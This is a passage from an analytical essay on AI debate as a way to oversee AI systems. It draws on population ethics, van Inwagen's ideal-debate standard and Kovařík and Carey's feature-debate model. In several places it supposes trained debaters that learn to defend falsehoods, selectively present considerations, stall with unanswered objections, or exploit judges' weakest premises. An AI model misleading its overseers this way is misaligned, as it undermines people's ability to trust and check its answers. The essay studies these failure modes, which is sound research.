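The judge could instead accept that every theory conflicts with some intuitions and ask which theory conflicts with them least. Counting the conflicts will not work, because the count depends on how one divides up the intuitions. For example, the Sadistic Conclusion and its stronger form could count as one objection to the critical-level view or two.

The judge can do better by considering how sure they are of each intuition. Suppose a judge gives the first of Parfit's four intuitions a probability of 0.8, the second and third 0.95 each, and the fourth 0.85. Once someone shows that the four conflict, the calculation used for Polus's thesis lowers the first to 0.48 and the fourth to 0.61, so the judge leans against the Repugnant Conclusion. If the judge starts with 0.85 for the first and 0.8 for the fourth, the two results are swapped. A difference of five percentage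 points, which the choice of examples could easily produce, decides which intuition the judge is more likely to keep.

Some comparisons are less close. Huemer compares the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough slightly good lives are better than a million wonderful ones, with the stronger sadistic conclusion, that enough slightly good lives are worse than a million horrible ones. A judge may dislike both and still be fairly sure that the second is worse. If the critical-level view, which implies the second, is false, this comparison helps the judge reject it, even though the judge has not found the right theory. But if the view is true, its honest defender will probably lose.

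### Debunking the intuition

Huemer doesn't rely only on comparing costs. He argues that several mistakes could explain why the enormous population seems worse:

- People may ask themselves which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live.
- They cannot picture the difference between a million and a billion.
- They underestimate how much small amounts add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet.
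- They may mistake a life slightly above zero for one slightly below it, because it is hard to weigh up everything good and bad in a life.

This could change a judge's view substantially. If Alice's explanation lowers the first judge's confidence in the fourth intuition from 0.85 to 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.29 for the fourth intuition and 0.65 for the first intuition, and the judge now leans towards the Repugnant Conclusion.

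But showing that people ignore large numbers does not show that the numbers matter. Huemer himself says that intuition would more or less ignore population size whether or not it is morally relevant. His explanation takes away some of Bob's evidence, but Alice still needs her other premises to establish her conclusion.

Bob can point out that several counterexamples to his theories also involve millions of people, so the same bias might affect them. Alice has a good answer because she can shrink the counterexamples to a few people, whom a judge can easily picture. If one person has a welfare of 100, adding a person at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and adding two people at 1 gives 34, so the average view still favours adding the unhappy person. With a threshold of 10, the critical-level view ranks adding one person at −1 above adding three people at 5.

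The judge can do the same with Bob's counterexample, since the total view also ranks 101 lives at welfare level 1 above a single life at level 100. If the judge no longer objects, the large numbers were probably responsible for much of the original reaction. If the judge still objects, Huemer's explanation is incomplete. Huemer describes a similar shift in judgments about pleasure. Some people think fifty years of ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure, but one second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure.

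Bob can also try to debunk Alice's premises. He might say that adding people seems harmless only because we imagine them already alive and glad of it, when in A they do not exist. This is a fair objection to Parfit's version but a weaker one to Huemer's, where the original people gain as well, so the change looks like an improvement whether or not the new people count. Both debaters can make debunking arguments, but some are better than others, and a debate could bring that out.

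### Dropping a condition

Another repair is for the judge to stop requiring theories to satisfy one of the intuitions. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They don't endorse the conclusion as a group, and they disagree about why implying it shouldn't disqualify a theory. Some think the intuition is unreliable, for reasons like Huemer's. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is well defined, or think that a theory's implications for realistic choices matter more than its implications for impossible ones. Their agreement carries some weight, although several of them, including Ng, had already defended the Repugnant Conclusion.

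Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, give a more formal reason. Philosophers usually compare the small and the huge population as if nobody else had ever lived, but every real choice leaves some people unaffected, at least those already dead. Suppose a trillion people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. Adding 1 billion people at 100 raises the average to about 0.1, while adding another trillion at 1 raises it to 0.5. So the average view sometimes prefers huge numbers of poor lives, even though philosophers adopted it partly to avoid that preference. Spears and Budolfson prove that every plausible theory has some implication of this sort, and conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion cannot help us choose between theories.

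The proof is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also needs the premise that the unaffected people make no difference to how repugnant the choice is. Bob can reject this premise. He might say that he is repelled by a whole world in which nobody's life is better than barely worth living, and that a world with a happy past is not like that.

If the judge drops the condition, Bob can no longer refute the total view by describing the enormous population, but Alice can still refute the average view by describing people in torment. Whether this advantage for Alice helps the truth depends on whether the intuition the judge dropped was false. Bob will then raise the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and the judge will have to decide whether to drop the intuition against that too.

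If, during the debate, the debaters can propose which condition to drop, each will choose the one that counts against their own position. If the people who write the judge's instructions choose it before the debate, they partly decide the moral question themselves.

Late in his career Parfit called his earlier reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion a mistake. He wrote that "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible", a remark that Zuber and colleagues quote with approval. This is good advice for a judge who has just heard a surprising argument, but it doesn't favour either side here. Bob can combine the second, third and fourth intuitions to prove that adding happy people sometimes makes the world worse. His argument is as valid as Alice's, and a judge who follows Parfit can't reject either one merely because its conclusion is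 implausible.

### Winning by showing that nobody knows

Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by justifiably claiming ignorance, but on many moral questions ignorance is too easy to claim. In population ethics, a debater can justify the claim by getting the judge to agree to each intuition separately and then going through the proof that they conflict. The judge can check every step, so this justification would be hard to fake.

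The proof shows that the judge's present intuitions don't settle the question, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer. Zuber and colleagues agree that we shouldn't doubt that ethics is coherent just because the Repugnant Conclusion follows from many plausible principles. The judge should therefore not let the plea win automatically, since a debater defending the true theory would then always lose to one with no theory. An opponent who gives a good reason to reject a particular intuition, such as evidence of a bias, should be able to beat the plea.

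Some decisions also cannot wait. Spears and Budolfson note that policies on climate, health insurance and education change how many people will live. But a debate about a policy may not need the right theory. Zuber and colleagues list the argument that theories that imply the Repugnant Conclusion and theories that avoid it may agree about every choice we can actually make. They certainly agree about some choices. For example, B is better than A+ on the total and average views, on a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, and on a person-affecting view that lets larger gains outweigh smaller losses. A debater who claims that we don't know whether to move from A+ to B should therefore lose.

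### When the advantage would return

Truth regains an advantage when the intuitions against the true theory are fewer, weaker or easier to debunk than those against its rivals. Suppose a judge starts undecided between a true theory and a false one. If each conflicts with one intuition that the judge holds with credence 0.85, the debate leaves the judge undecided. If the false theory conflicts with two such intuitions, and they are independent, the judge ends up about 87% confident in the true theory. If the two are versions of the same intuition, the second adds no evidence. Strength also matters, as it did with Polus, because a judge gives up a weak intuition more readily than a strong one.

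Huemer lists five questions that a judge could use to decide which intuition should give way. Does it conflict with other firmly held intuitions? Could a bias explain it? Do several independent arguments count against it? Does it lack support from other intuitions or from a theory? Does the opposite view have a natural explanation? He answers yes to all five for the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. If he is right and the total view is true, an honest debater has a good chance of winning with it, even though most people initially reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

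If the total view is false, however, Alice could still win with the same ready-made arguments when Bob's only defence of the truth is one strong intuition that he cannot explain. The five questions favour simple, systematic theories, and the true theory of population ethics may be neither.

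## Van Inwagen's ideal debate: can a neutral audience be convinced?

Population ethics might be an unusually difficult subject, but the philosopher Peter van Inwagen thinks that no known argument for a substantive thesis succeeds in any area of philosophy. He judges success by an imaginary debate that closely resembles AI debate, except that everyone in it reasons perfectly.

### The test

In *The Problem of Evil*, van Inwagen (2005) evaluates the argument that God doesn't exist because an all-powerful and morally perfect being would not allow evil. He imagines an atheist presenting this argument to an audience of agnostics while a theist tries to stop her from converting them. The agnostics are highly intelligent, rational, well informed and always attentive. They want to know whether God exists but have no preference about the answer.

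His Gifford Lectures, published as a book with the same title in 2006, make this a general standard. An argument succeeds if an ideal advocate with unlimited time could use it to bring an audience of ideal agnostics to accept its conclusion, despite the best efforts of an ideal critic. Van Inwagen considers this fairer than requiring an argument to convert a determined opponent. He doubts that any argument for a substantive thesis could do that, however rational the opponent.

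The debaters therefore ask only whether the agnostics will accept a premise. Socrates, by contrast, wanted his opponent Polus as his only witness. An AI debater, like van Inwagen's atheist, never needs its opponent to agree.

The critic has the easier job, because he wins if the agnostics remain agnostic. Van Inwagen compares him to someone defending a friend, Clarissa, who left her small children alone late at night. Aunt Harriet concludes that Clarissa is an unfit mother. The defender replies that one of the children may have fallen ill and that Clarissa, who has no phone, may have gone to get help. He claims only that this is a real possibility, which is enough to block Aunt Harriet's conclusion. A far-fetched story would not be enough, just as a lawyer can't raise doubts by suggesting that the client has an unknown identical twin.

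### Why he thinks that no argument passes

Van Inwagen's evidence is how much philosophers disagree. He reasons that if a well-known argument for a substantive thesis could convert ideal agnostics, philosophers would probably agree on that thesis more than they agree on any substantive thesis now. One of his examples of such a thesis is that free will is incompatible with determinism. He allows exceptions for minor theses, such as that knowledge is not just justified true belief. Edmund Gettier convinced almost all philosophers of that in 1963 with cases where someone's justified belief is true only by luck.

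Surveys show that philosophers disagree about normative ethics, the search for general theories of right and wrong. David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) reports a 2009 survey of some 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of whom responded. Of the respondents, 26% favored deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. Another 24% favored consequentialism, on which only results matter, and 18% favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The other 32% gave some other answer. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by David Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 philosophers and let them choose more than one theory. Between 30% and 40% chose each of the three.

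Philosophers agree more about some cases than about theories. In a 2009 survey, 68% said they would divert the trolley and only 8% said they would not. AI debates will often be about cases and policies, so disagreement about theories may exaggerate how hard it is to convince a judge. The agreement could still be mistaken, and philosophers' ratings of the trolley case depended on the order in which they saw the cases.

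### Better arguments, same disagreement

Chalmers agrees that philosophers have converged much less than scientists have. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems, and mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

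Chalmers explains this by what he calls premise deniability. Mathematicians and scientists can reach surprising conclusions from premises that nearly everyone accepts. Philosophers usually need a further premise, which an opponent can reject without much embarrassment. Suppose Alice argues that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong because it is wrong to support the infliction of great suffering for a small pleasure. Bob can accept everything she says about farms and still deny that animal suffering matters that much, or that a single purchase supports anything. The judge may find these denials unattractive, but neither is as implausible as denying an axiom of arithmetic.

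So arguments produce what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement. Philosophers learn what else they must accept to keep their view, and they replace crude versions with better ones. For example, when Chalmers informally asked philosophers for arguments that nearly all of them accept, some suggested the case of the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. They meant it as an objection to simple forms of utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Utilitarians can give up the simple version and remain utilitarians by adopting a two-level theory, in which people should follow everyday rules against killing because doing so has the best results in the long run.

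The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point in the 1983 introduction to his collected papers. He wrote that philosophical theories "are never refuted conclusively", then added that Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel may have managed it. Lewis said that a theory survives its refutation at a price. The two-level utilitarian, for example, still has to say that killing the patient would be best if it really had no further bad effects. Philosophers can establish fairly conclusively what a theory commits them to, but must then decide which commitments to accept.

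If Bob hides a counterintuitive consequence of his view, Alice can expose it, and the judge can check that she is right. The judge must still weigh whether that consequence is reason enough to reject the view, and in population ethics every theory has counterintuitive consequences. Chalmers also notes that the arguments nearly all philosophers accept are mostly arguments against fairly specific views. A debate is therefore more likely to settle whether a stated principle has exceptions than which moral theory is true.

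### Is the standard too strict?

Van Inwagen's observation that philosophers disagree is stronger than the inference he draws from it. Chalmers objects that real people are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show what ideal agnostics would do. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, argues that philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand, so philosophers might go on disagreeing even if some of their arguments were conclusive. Many philosophers also have positions to defend. Chalmers thinks he has persuaded more people on questions where they had no strong commitments, such as whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind, than on the relation between mind and body.

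Chalmers does accept a more modest pessimism about competent agnostics, who reason as well as many human philosophers do but not ideally. He thinks few arguments for positive philosophical conclusions would persuade all of them, because the ablest philosophers disagree about as much as the rest. This case is closer to AI debate, where the judges are also imperfect.

Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly, in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), reject van Inwagen's standard itself, arguing that it breaks down for the best possible arguments. If an argument is so good that any ideal reasoner would accept its conclusion, ideal reasoners have presumably accepted it already, so no ideal agnostics remain to convert. Van Inwagen could answer that his agnostics need to reason perfectly only about the arguments they hear, and need not have thought of every argument beforehand. The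 objection is more troubling for obvious moral truths, because it is hard to imagine a rational, well-informed person who has no opinion about whether torturing people for fun is wrong.

David Alexander argues that, if van Inwagen is right, every agnostic should always remain agnostic, and anyone who holds a philosophical thesis must do so for non-philosophical reasons. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, in *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, point out that if all philosophical arguments fail, it isn't very interesting to learn that the argument from evil fails too. They suggest a standard on which success can come in degrees, so a judge could say that one argument is better than another even if neither would convince everyone.

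Ballantyne asks whether philosophy contains any knockdown arguments. He defines one, roughly, as an argument that would make it strongly irrational not to accept the conclusion, for anyone who understands it and has no reason to doubt that they do. Geologists have knockdown arguments that the continents are moving. If continents are moving, then something moves, which is a philosophical thesis, since the ancient philosopher Zeno denied it. Similarly, the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world didn't begin five minutes ago. Ballantyne concludes that anyone who accepts knockdown arguments in geology and history should accept some in philosophy.

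John Keller replied that an argument can be conclusive in one setting and beg the question in another. A historian can take for granted that records from 1925 are what they seem, but a philosopher arguing with someone who thinks the world began five minutes ago cannot. The same difficulty arises in ethics when a debater argues against the view that nothing is right or wrong by saying that slavery was wrong, so some things are wrong. Most judges would find this convincing, but a debater who defends that view will say that the premise assumes what the other debater has to prove.

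Keller's objection matters less in AI debate than in philosophy, because the judge rarely shares such extreme doubts. If the judge is much surer that slavery was wrong than of any argument that nothing is wrong, Alice should win. But Ballantyne defines knockdown arguments in terms of evidence, so they can have false conclusions. Before Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, he says, physicists plausibly had knockdown arguments that light travels through an ether, which doesn't exist. A judge who reasons perfectly well could likewise have strong evidence for a false moral premise that everyone around them accepts.

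### What happened in an ethics class

These disputes concern ideal audiences, but Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether a philosophical argument moves ordinary ones. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* reports their controlled study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. One group read an article arguing for vegetarianism, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The other did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

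The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, meat appeared in 52% of the larger purchases by both groups. Afterwards the figure was 45% for the students who had studied meat and still 52% for the others. So some students seem to have changed their eating as well as their stated views.

The 14-point difference is far short of converting everybody, but it could change who wins a debate. If 100 judges resembled these students, Alice would have about 14 more votes after the class than without it. But the students mostly heard one side, and nobody was trying to win them back. The study also could not show whether the argument, the video or the influence of other students caused the change. And since philosophers disagree about eating meat, we cannot tell from the study whether the students who changed their minds moved towards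 the truth.

### Winning without converting everyone

Van Inwagen requires the whole audience to accept the conclusion. For training, it would be enough if the better-supported side won more often than not. An argument can easily meet this standard and still fail van Inwagen's. If each of 100 agnostics independently had a 99% chance of being convinced, the chance of convincing all of them would be 37%.

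A debater can win without converting even a single judge. In the earlier calculation about Alice and Bob's conflicting premises, the judge ended up two thirds confident in Alice's claim. An agnostic who was that confident would probably remain agnostic, so Alice would fail van Inwagen's test, but a judge who has to pick a winner should pick her. If acceptance meant a credence of 0.95, she would need to raise the judge's credence in her premises from 0.8 to about 0.98.

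A small advantage can also have a large effect on what AI systems learn. If the true answer wins 55% of debates between equally skilled debaters, a debater that wants to win should choose it every time. But training has to detect the advantage first. It would take about 400 debates for a 55% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%, and about 10,000 for a 51% win rate. A model that predicts human verdicts could judge that many debates with little compute.

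However, the advantage has to hold for each kind of question that the debater can tell apart. If truth wins 70% of debates about promises and 40% of debates about animals, it may win most debates overall, but the debater will learn to tell the truth about promises and defend falsehoods about animals. A small advantage can also be reversed by wording, since even the smaller estimate of the wording effect described earlier is about nine points, which is enough to overturn an advantage of five.

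Van Inwagen's pessimism about unanimous agreement therefore does not apply to AI debate. His evidence from philosophers does not directly apply either, because a judge may have no position to defend and may be deciding a case on which most people agree. He also claims only that well-known arguments fail, and an AI debater might find a new one.

The problem of deniable premises does carry over to AI debate. Training would teach Bob which premise in each moral argument the judge is most willing to give up, and he would attack that premise whether or not it was true. So truth keeps its advantage only if judges hold true premises more firmly than false ones, which is the condition the refutation of Polus raised. We can't tell from disagreement among philosophers whether judges do.

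The problem of agnosticism also arises in AI debate if judges reward debaters for showing that nobody knows the answer. If van Inwagen is right, a skilled debater could make that case against any argument for a moral theory, and the judge would keep hearing "we don't know yet". Judges could avoid this by asking which answer is better supported, and accepting "we don't know" only when the two sides are nearly equal. They would then get more answers but hold them with less confidence.

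The lower standard also makes a win harder to interpret. Van Inwagen's agnostics cannot be flattered, frightened or confused, so an argument that convinces them must do so through its reasons. A real judge might prefer Alice's answer for something else, such as her phrasing. When a debater wins 55% of the time, nobody can tell from that result alone whether truth or technique made the difference.

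The gap between debaters and judges may also grow. Van Inwagen thinks humans are probably not intelligent enough to answer the big philosophical questions. Chalmers thinks this is an open question, and says that if van Inwagen is right, more intelligent artificial beings might eventually find the answers. For AI debate to work, the judge would also have to recognise each premise as true, or at least as more credible than the other side's premises, and making the debaters more intelligent does not improve the judge's intuitions.

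## A mathematical model: debaters who choose which considerations to show

A debater can win without disputing any premise, by choosing which true considerations the judge hears. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model called feature debate, where debaters can only choose which considerations to show.

In the model, the world is a possibly endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A question asks for a number that depends on the features, such as the probability that some claim is true. Alice and Bob know every feature, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. Alice and Bob each state an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N* of them. The judge updates on each feature by the rules of probability to reach a final estimate. Each debater loses points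 for the distance between their own answer and the estimate, and gains points for the opponent's distance. If the estimate is 0.7, Alice said 0.9 and Bob said 0.2, then Alice scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and Bob scores −0.3.

The judge can check only one feature per debate, but that is enough to deter lying because an opponent can point out a lie for the judge to check. Kovařík and Carey therefore assume that every statement is true. They also assume that the judge updates as if nobody had picked the features.

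The model is easy to apply to moral intuitions, though Kovařík and Carey don't do so. A feature can be a moral consideration, such as the fact that the man on the footbridge would die as a means of saving the others, and the judge can check it by consulting their own reaction. A debater can't successfully lie about that reaction. But the check shows only that the judge has the reaction, so a debater can use a mistaken intuition as easily as a sound one.

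### How many rounds the truth needs

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the truth wins, because an honest debater can use their *N* turns to reveal every relevant feature, whatever the opponent does. Kovařík and Carey prove that this guarantee fails when the answer depends on *N* + 1 features. The judge's error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages ½ over all worlds.

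The judge needs fewer rounds if the features become less important in a known way. Suppose the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on, and each turn halves the range of possible values for one feature. An honest debater can then concentrate on the most important features. The proof implies that the error is at most 19% of the possible variation after 10 rounds and less than 1% after 55.

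A judge of a moral question seldom has such a ranking. A judge who knew that the number of lives saved matters more than anything else a debater could mention would already have settled much of the trolley dispute.

### Questions on which an honest debater loses

Some questions are unfair because one side needs many more statements than the other. Let the answer be 1 if *K* features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise:

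*φ* = *W*₁ and *W*₂ and … and *W*ₖ

Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they all equal 1, Alice has to reveal all *K* to prove it, while Bob only has to talk about something else. After she has revealed *n* of them, the judge's estimate of the probability that they all equal 1 is 1/2^(*K*−*n*). With ten features and seven rounds, the estimate is ⅛ and Bob wins, although he is wrong.

The claim that an act is permissible has a similar form, because it requires that no objection to the act is sound. In an ordinary debate, Alice could say that there is no sound objection and challenge Bob to name one, but feature debate doesn't allow such general claims. Kovařík and Carey think general claims, which commit a debater to something an opponent can show to be false, are critical to the success of debate. On a moral question, however, Bob can usually name something that sounds like an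 objection, so Alice's challenge helps only if the judge can tell that the objection is bad.

Suppose instead that the answer is 1 if an odd number of the *K* features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at ½ until the last feature is revealed, because that feature could always reverse the answer. Unless one debater has time to reveal all *K* features, both debaters do best by answering ½, which is wrong in every world.

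The estimate can also swing from one extreme to the other. Suppose there are ten features, the judge gives each a 1% chance of being 1, and all of them are 1, so the right answer is 0. The judge's estimate starts at 0.09, rises to 0.92 after the first statement, falls to 0.07 after the second and rises to 0.93 after the third. The judge is confident throughout and wrong after every odd-numbered statement, including the ninth, when the estimate is 0.99. A moral discussion swings in this way when each consideration cancels the one before. For example, someone broke a promise, which seems wrong. She had made it under threat, which seems to excuse her. But she knew the threat was a joke, which seems to remove the excuse.

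A dishonest debater can also stall. Take a question whose right answer is *f*, and multiply *f* by a term *S*:

*S* = 0 if *W*ₘ = 1 and *W*ₙ ≠ 1; otherwise *S* = 1

Feature *m* is an unlikely problem and feature *n* is an equally unlikely solution to it. Suppose *f* is 1 and both the problem and the solution exist. Bob, who has answered 0, reveals the problem, and the judge's estimate drops to 0 because the judge has no reason to expect the solution. Alice then has to use a turn to reveal the solution. Kovařík and Carey add that a problem may need several features to resolve it. If each problem needs four, Alice needs 12 turns to resolve three problems, which is more than she has in a ten-round debate.

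In the debate about kidneys, Bob might say that the seller is desperately poor. This is true of many sellers, and it suggests exploitation. Bob can say it in one sentence, but to remove the suggestion Alice may have to show four things: that the seller understood the operation, had other ways to earn money, received a fair price and was free to withdraw.

### Who speaks last

The last speaker can make a point that nobody has time to answer. Suppose one debater tries to raise the judge's final estimate and the other tries to lower it. With perfect play, the estimate is at least as high when the debater raising it speaks second as when the debater lowering it does, since the second speaker always gets to respond. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between these two estimates. If the debaters give different answers in this range, the second speaker gains the distance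 between those answers.

Suppose the two numbers are 0.3 and 0.7. A debater does equally well with any answer in between, and the truth must be at least 0.2 from one end of that range, so the worst-case error is at least 0.2, or half the gap. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of the speakers. If this makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

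The test is useful for moral questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Experimenters have measured an advantage for the second speaker when language models debate moral dilemmas. But a debate can still fail even if it passes the test. For example, when Alice needs ten statements and has seven, the judge's estimate is ⅛ in either order.

### When considerations add up

Much moral argument consists of listing considerations for and against a claim. Kovařík and Carey model such lists by treating the considerations as independent evidence, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning one consideration would tell us nothing about the others.

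The mathematics is easiest in log-odds. The log-odds of a claim with probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 0 means the claim is as likely to be true as false, a positive number means it is more likely true, and a negative number means it is more likely false. With natural logarithms, log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88%. The strength of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When the judge learns something new, the judge adds its strength to the log-odds.

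Alice, who defends the claim, reveals only evidence for it, starting with the strongest, and Bob does the same for evidence against it. After *N* rounds, the judge's log-odds are

prior + Alice's *N* strongest − Bob's *N* strongest

The order of speaking doesn't matter. Both debaters do best to open with the probability that corresponds to this total. The correct log-odds are the prior plus all of Alice's evidence minus all of Bob's, so the judge's error is the difference between what Alice left out and what Bob left out.

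Suppose the judge starts undecided. Alice has 3 considerations of strength 2, and Bob has 40 of strength 0.3.

| Rounds | Alice's total | Bob's total | Judge's log-odds | Judge's probability for Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +1.7 | 85% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9 | +5.1 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | +3 | 95% |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 21 | 6 | 6.3 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 40 | 6 | 12 | −6 | 0.2% |

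After three rounds the judge is almost certain of a claim that is almost certainly false given all the evidence. Alice has nothing useful left after the third round and makes only irrelevant remarks, but Bob doesn't overtake her until the 21st. Irving and colleagues worried that debate would handle such combinations of evidence badly, and here the mistake would also be hard to notice. Because skilled debaters can predict the result, both would open a three-round debate by saying 99.4%. A user who took a trained debater's opening answer would see no disagreement, and reversing the speakers would not change this.

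A judge could get a better result by refusing irrelevant remarks. Alice would then have to reveal evidence against herself once she ran out of evidence in her favor, and Bob would overtake her in the 12th round.

The judge could also work out how much the unseen evidence might change the verdict. Kovařík and Carey show how to do this when the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first and the judge knows how many features there are. After three rounds, 37 of the 43 considerations remain. Bob's last one had a strength of 0.3, so the rest could favour him by as much as 37 × 0.3 = 11.1, which would take the judge from +5.1 to −6, as happens in the example. A judge who did this calculation would know that three rounds were too few. But nobody can count the moral considerations that bear on a question, and the strength of the next one Bob thinks of doesn't show how many others there are.

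The example also assumes that Bob's 40 considerations are separate. If they were 40 versions of a single intuition, such as the footbridge case with 40 different people on the bridge, they should count once, and the correct log-odds would be 6 − 0.3 = +5.7. The short debate would then have given nearly the right answer, and a judge who listened for 40 rounds and counted each version separately would be badly wrong. So a longer debate improves the verdict only if somebody can recognise repetition, and the judge cannot tell from their reaction to each case whether the cases are independent.

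### Endless intuitions on both sides

To calculate the error, Kovařík and Carey assume that the total evidence is unlimited for at most one side. Suppose Alice's considerations have strengths 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, each half the last, while Bob has an endless supply of strength 0.3. Alice's total never reaches 4, while Bob's grows without limit. Bob takes the lead in the 14th round and keeps it, so a debate of at least 14 rounds reaches the right answer.

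In the trolley debate, however, both sides seemed able to go on inventing cases. If both have an endless supply of considerations of strength *s*, the judge's log-odds after *N* rounds are

prior + *Ns* − *Ns* = prior

The judge ends where they started, however long the debate lasts. There is also no correct total for the judge to miss, because the total depends on the order in which we count the considerations. If we count one of Alice's for each of Bob's, the total keeps returning to the prior. If we count two of hers for each of his, it grows without limit, even though we still eventually count every consideration on both sides.

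There may still be a right answer, since the evidence may lie in how common each kind of intuition is. Suppose that each consideration points towards the truth with probability 0.6, which gives it a strength of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If Alice's claim is true, then of 100 considerations drawn at random, about 60 will favour it and 40 will count against it. The judge's log-odds will rise by about 20 × 0.405 = 8.1, and a judge who started undecided will be more than 99.9% sure of the truth. But if Alice and Bob choose the considerations, she will show 100 that favour the claim, he will show 100 that count against it, and the judge will learn nothing. Even a judge who took this selection into account would learn only that each side had at least 100 considerations to show, which the judge already knew.

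In this situation a debate does worse than a random sample. One remedy would be to have people who don't know what the debate will be about write a large set of cases beforehand, and to have the judge react to a random selection. The debaters could then argue about what the reactions show. This would reduce the debaters' influence but give some to the people who wrote the cases.

Truth regains an advantage if its intuitions are stronger. If each of Alice's considerations is stronger than Bob's by *d*, the judge's log-odds are

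prior + *Nd*

Even a small *d* is enough to persuade the judge over many rounds. If *d* is 0.1, a judge who starts undecided will be 73% sure of Alice's claim after 10 rounds and 95% sure after 30. A judge who starts with log-odds of −2 (a probability of 12%) will be undecided after 20 rounds and will favour her from then on. The condition is much the same as in the refutation of Polus, where truth had an advantage if the judge was more confident of the premises against a false claim than of those against a true one.

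But the formula applies equally to false claims. If the judge's intuitions in favour of a false claim are stronger by 0.1, the judge will be 95% sure of that claim after 30 rounds, and surer still with more rounds. A judge raised to see some group of people as inferior, for example, may react strongly to an endless supply of cases that support the prejudice.

As with Polus, true claims don't gain an advantage just because the intuitions behind them are stronger on average, since each debater shows only the best *N*. If Bob has a thousand weak intuitions and ten strong ones, he will show only the strong ones in a ten-round debate.

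In this model, truth keeps its advantage on a moral question if the strongest considerations for the true answer outweigh the strongest considerations against it in the time available, or if the other side runs out of considerations. A claim can be true without meeting either condition. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because the debaters can add considerations but cannot argue that one of the opponent's should not count. In a real debate, Alice could try to debunk Bob's intuition or show that two of his cases are the same. Each success would reduce his total, though he could do the same to her.

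### Do moral considerations add up?

The formula also assumes that a consideration has the same strength whatever else is true. Shelly Kagan (1988) attacked a similar assumption in *The additive fallacy*, which he called the Additive Assumption. The assumption is that we can find out whether an act is right by adding up the separate effects of everything that counts for or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* covers the dispute.

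Kagan's example was an argument James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Smith seems no worse than Jones. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If moral considerations add up, his reasoning is sound. The difference between the two totals is then the weight of the one thing that changed, and if that weight is zero in this case, it is zero in every case.

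Kagan replied that in another pair of cases, also differing only in that one is a killing, the killing can seem far worse. Suppose a driver is rushing to save five people from drowning. In one version, she drives past a sixth person, who drowns. In the other, she runs over a sixth person lying in the road. Most people would find running someone over much harder to justify. By Rachels's method, his own pair proves that killing is no worse than letting die and Kagan's proves that it is worse, so either the method is faulty or one of the pairs is a bad one. Kagan also asked why we should add the considerations together rather than, say, multiply them. If we multiply, one consideration can change how much another counts, and the difference between killing and letting die might count for little when both people want the victim dead.

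This gives Bob a reply he didn't use in the trolley debate. Alice argued that diverting the trolley on the loop is permissible even though it uses a person as a means, so using someone as a means can't be what makes pushing the man wrong. Bob can say that using someone as a means may matter on the footbridge without mattering on the loop. The reply is legitimate, but it makes his view harder to test, because he could say the same about any case Alice came up with. A judge should ask him what about the footbridge makes the difference.

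Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives an example that no set of weights can fit. A bomb that would destroy all life on Earth goes off if exactly one of two guarded switches changes position. Two villains don't know about each other, and each plans to reach a different switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. Let the first villain's success have weight *w*₁ as a reason to panic and his failure −*w*₁, and let the second have *w*₂ and −*w*₂. The weights would have to meet four conditions:

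- Only the first gets through, so we ought to panic: *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 0
- Only the second gets through, so we ought to panic: −*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0
- Both get through, so we ought not to panic: *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0
- Neither gets through, so we ought not to panic: −*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0

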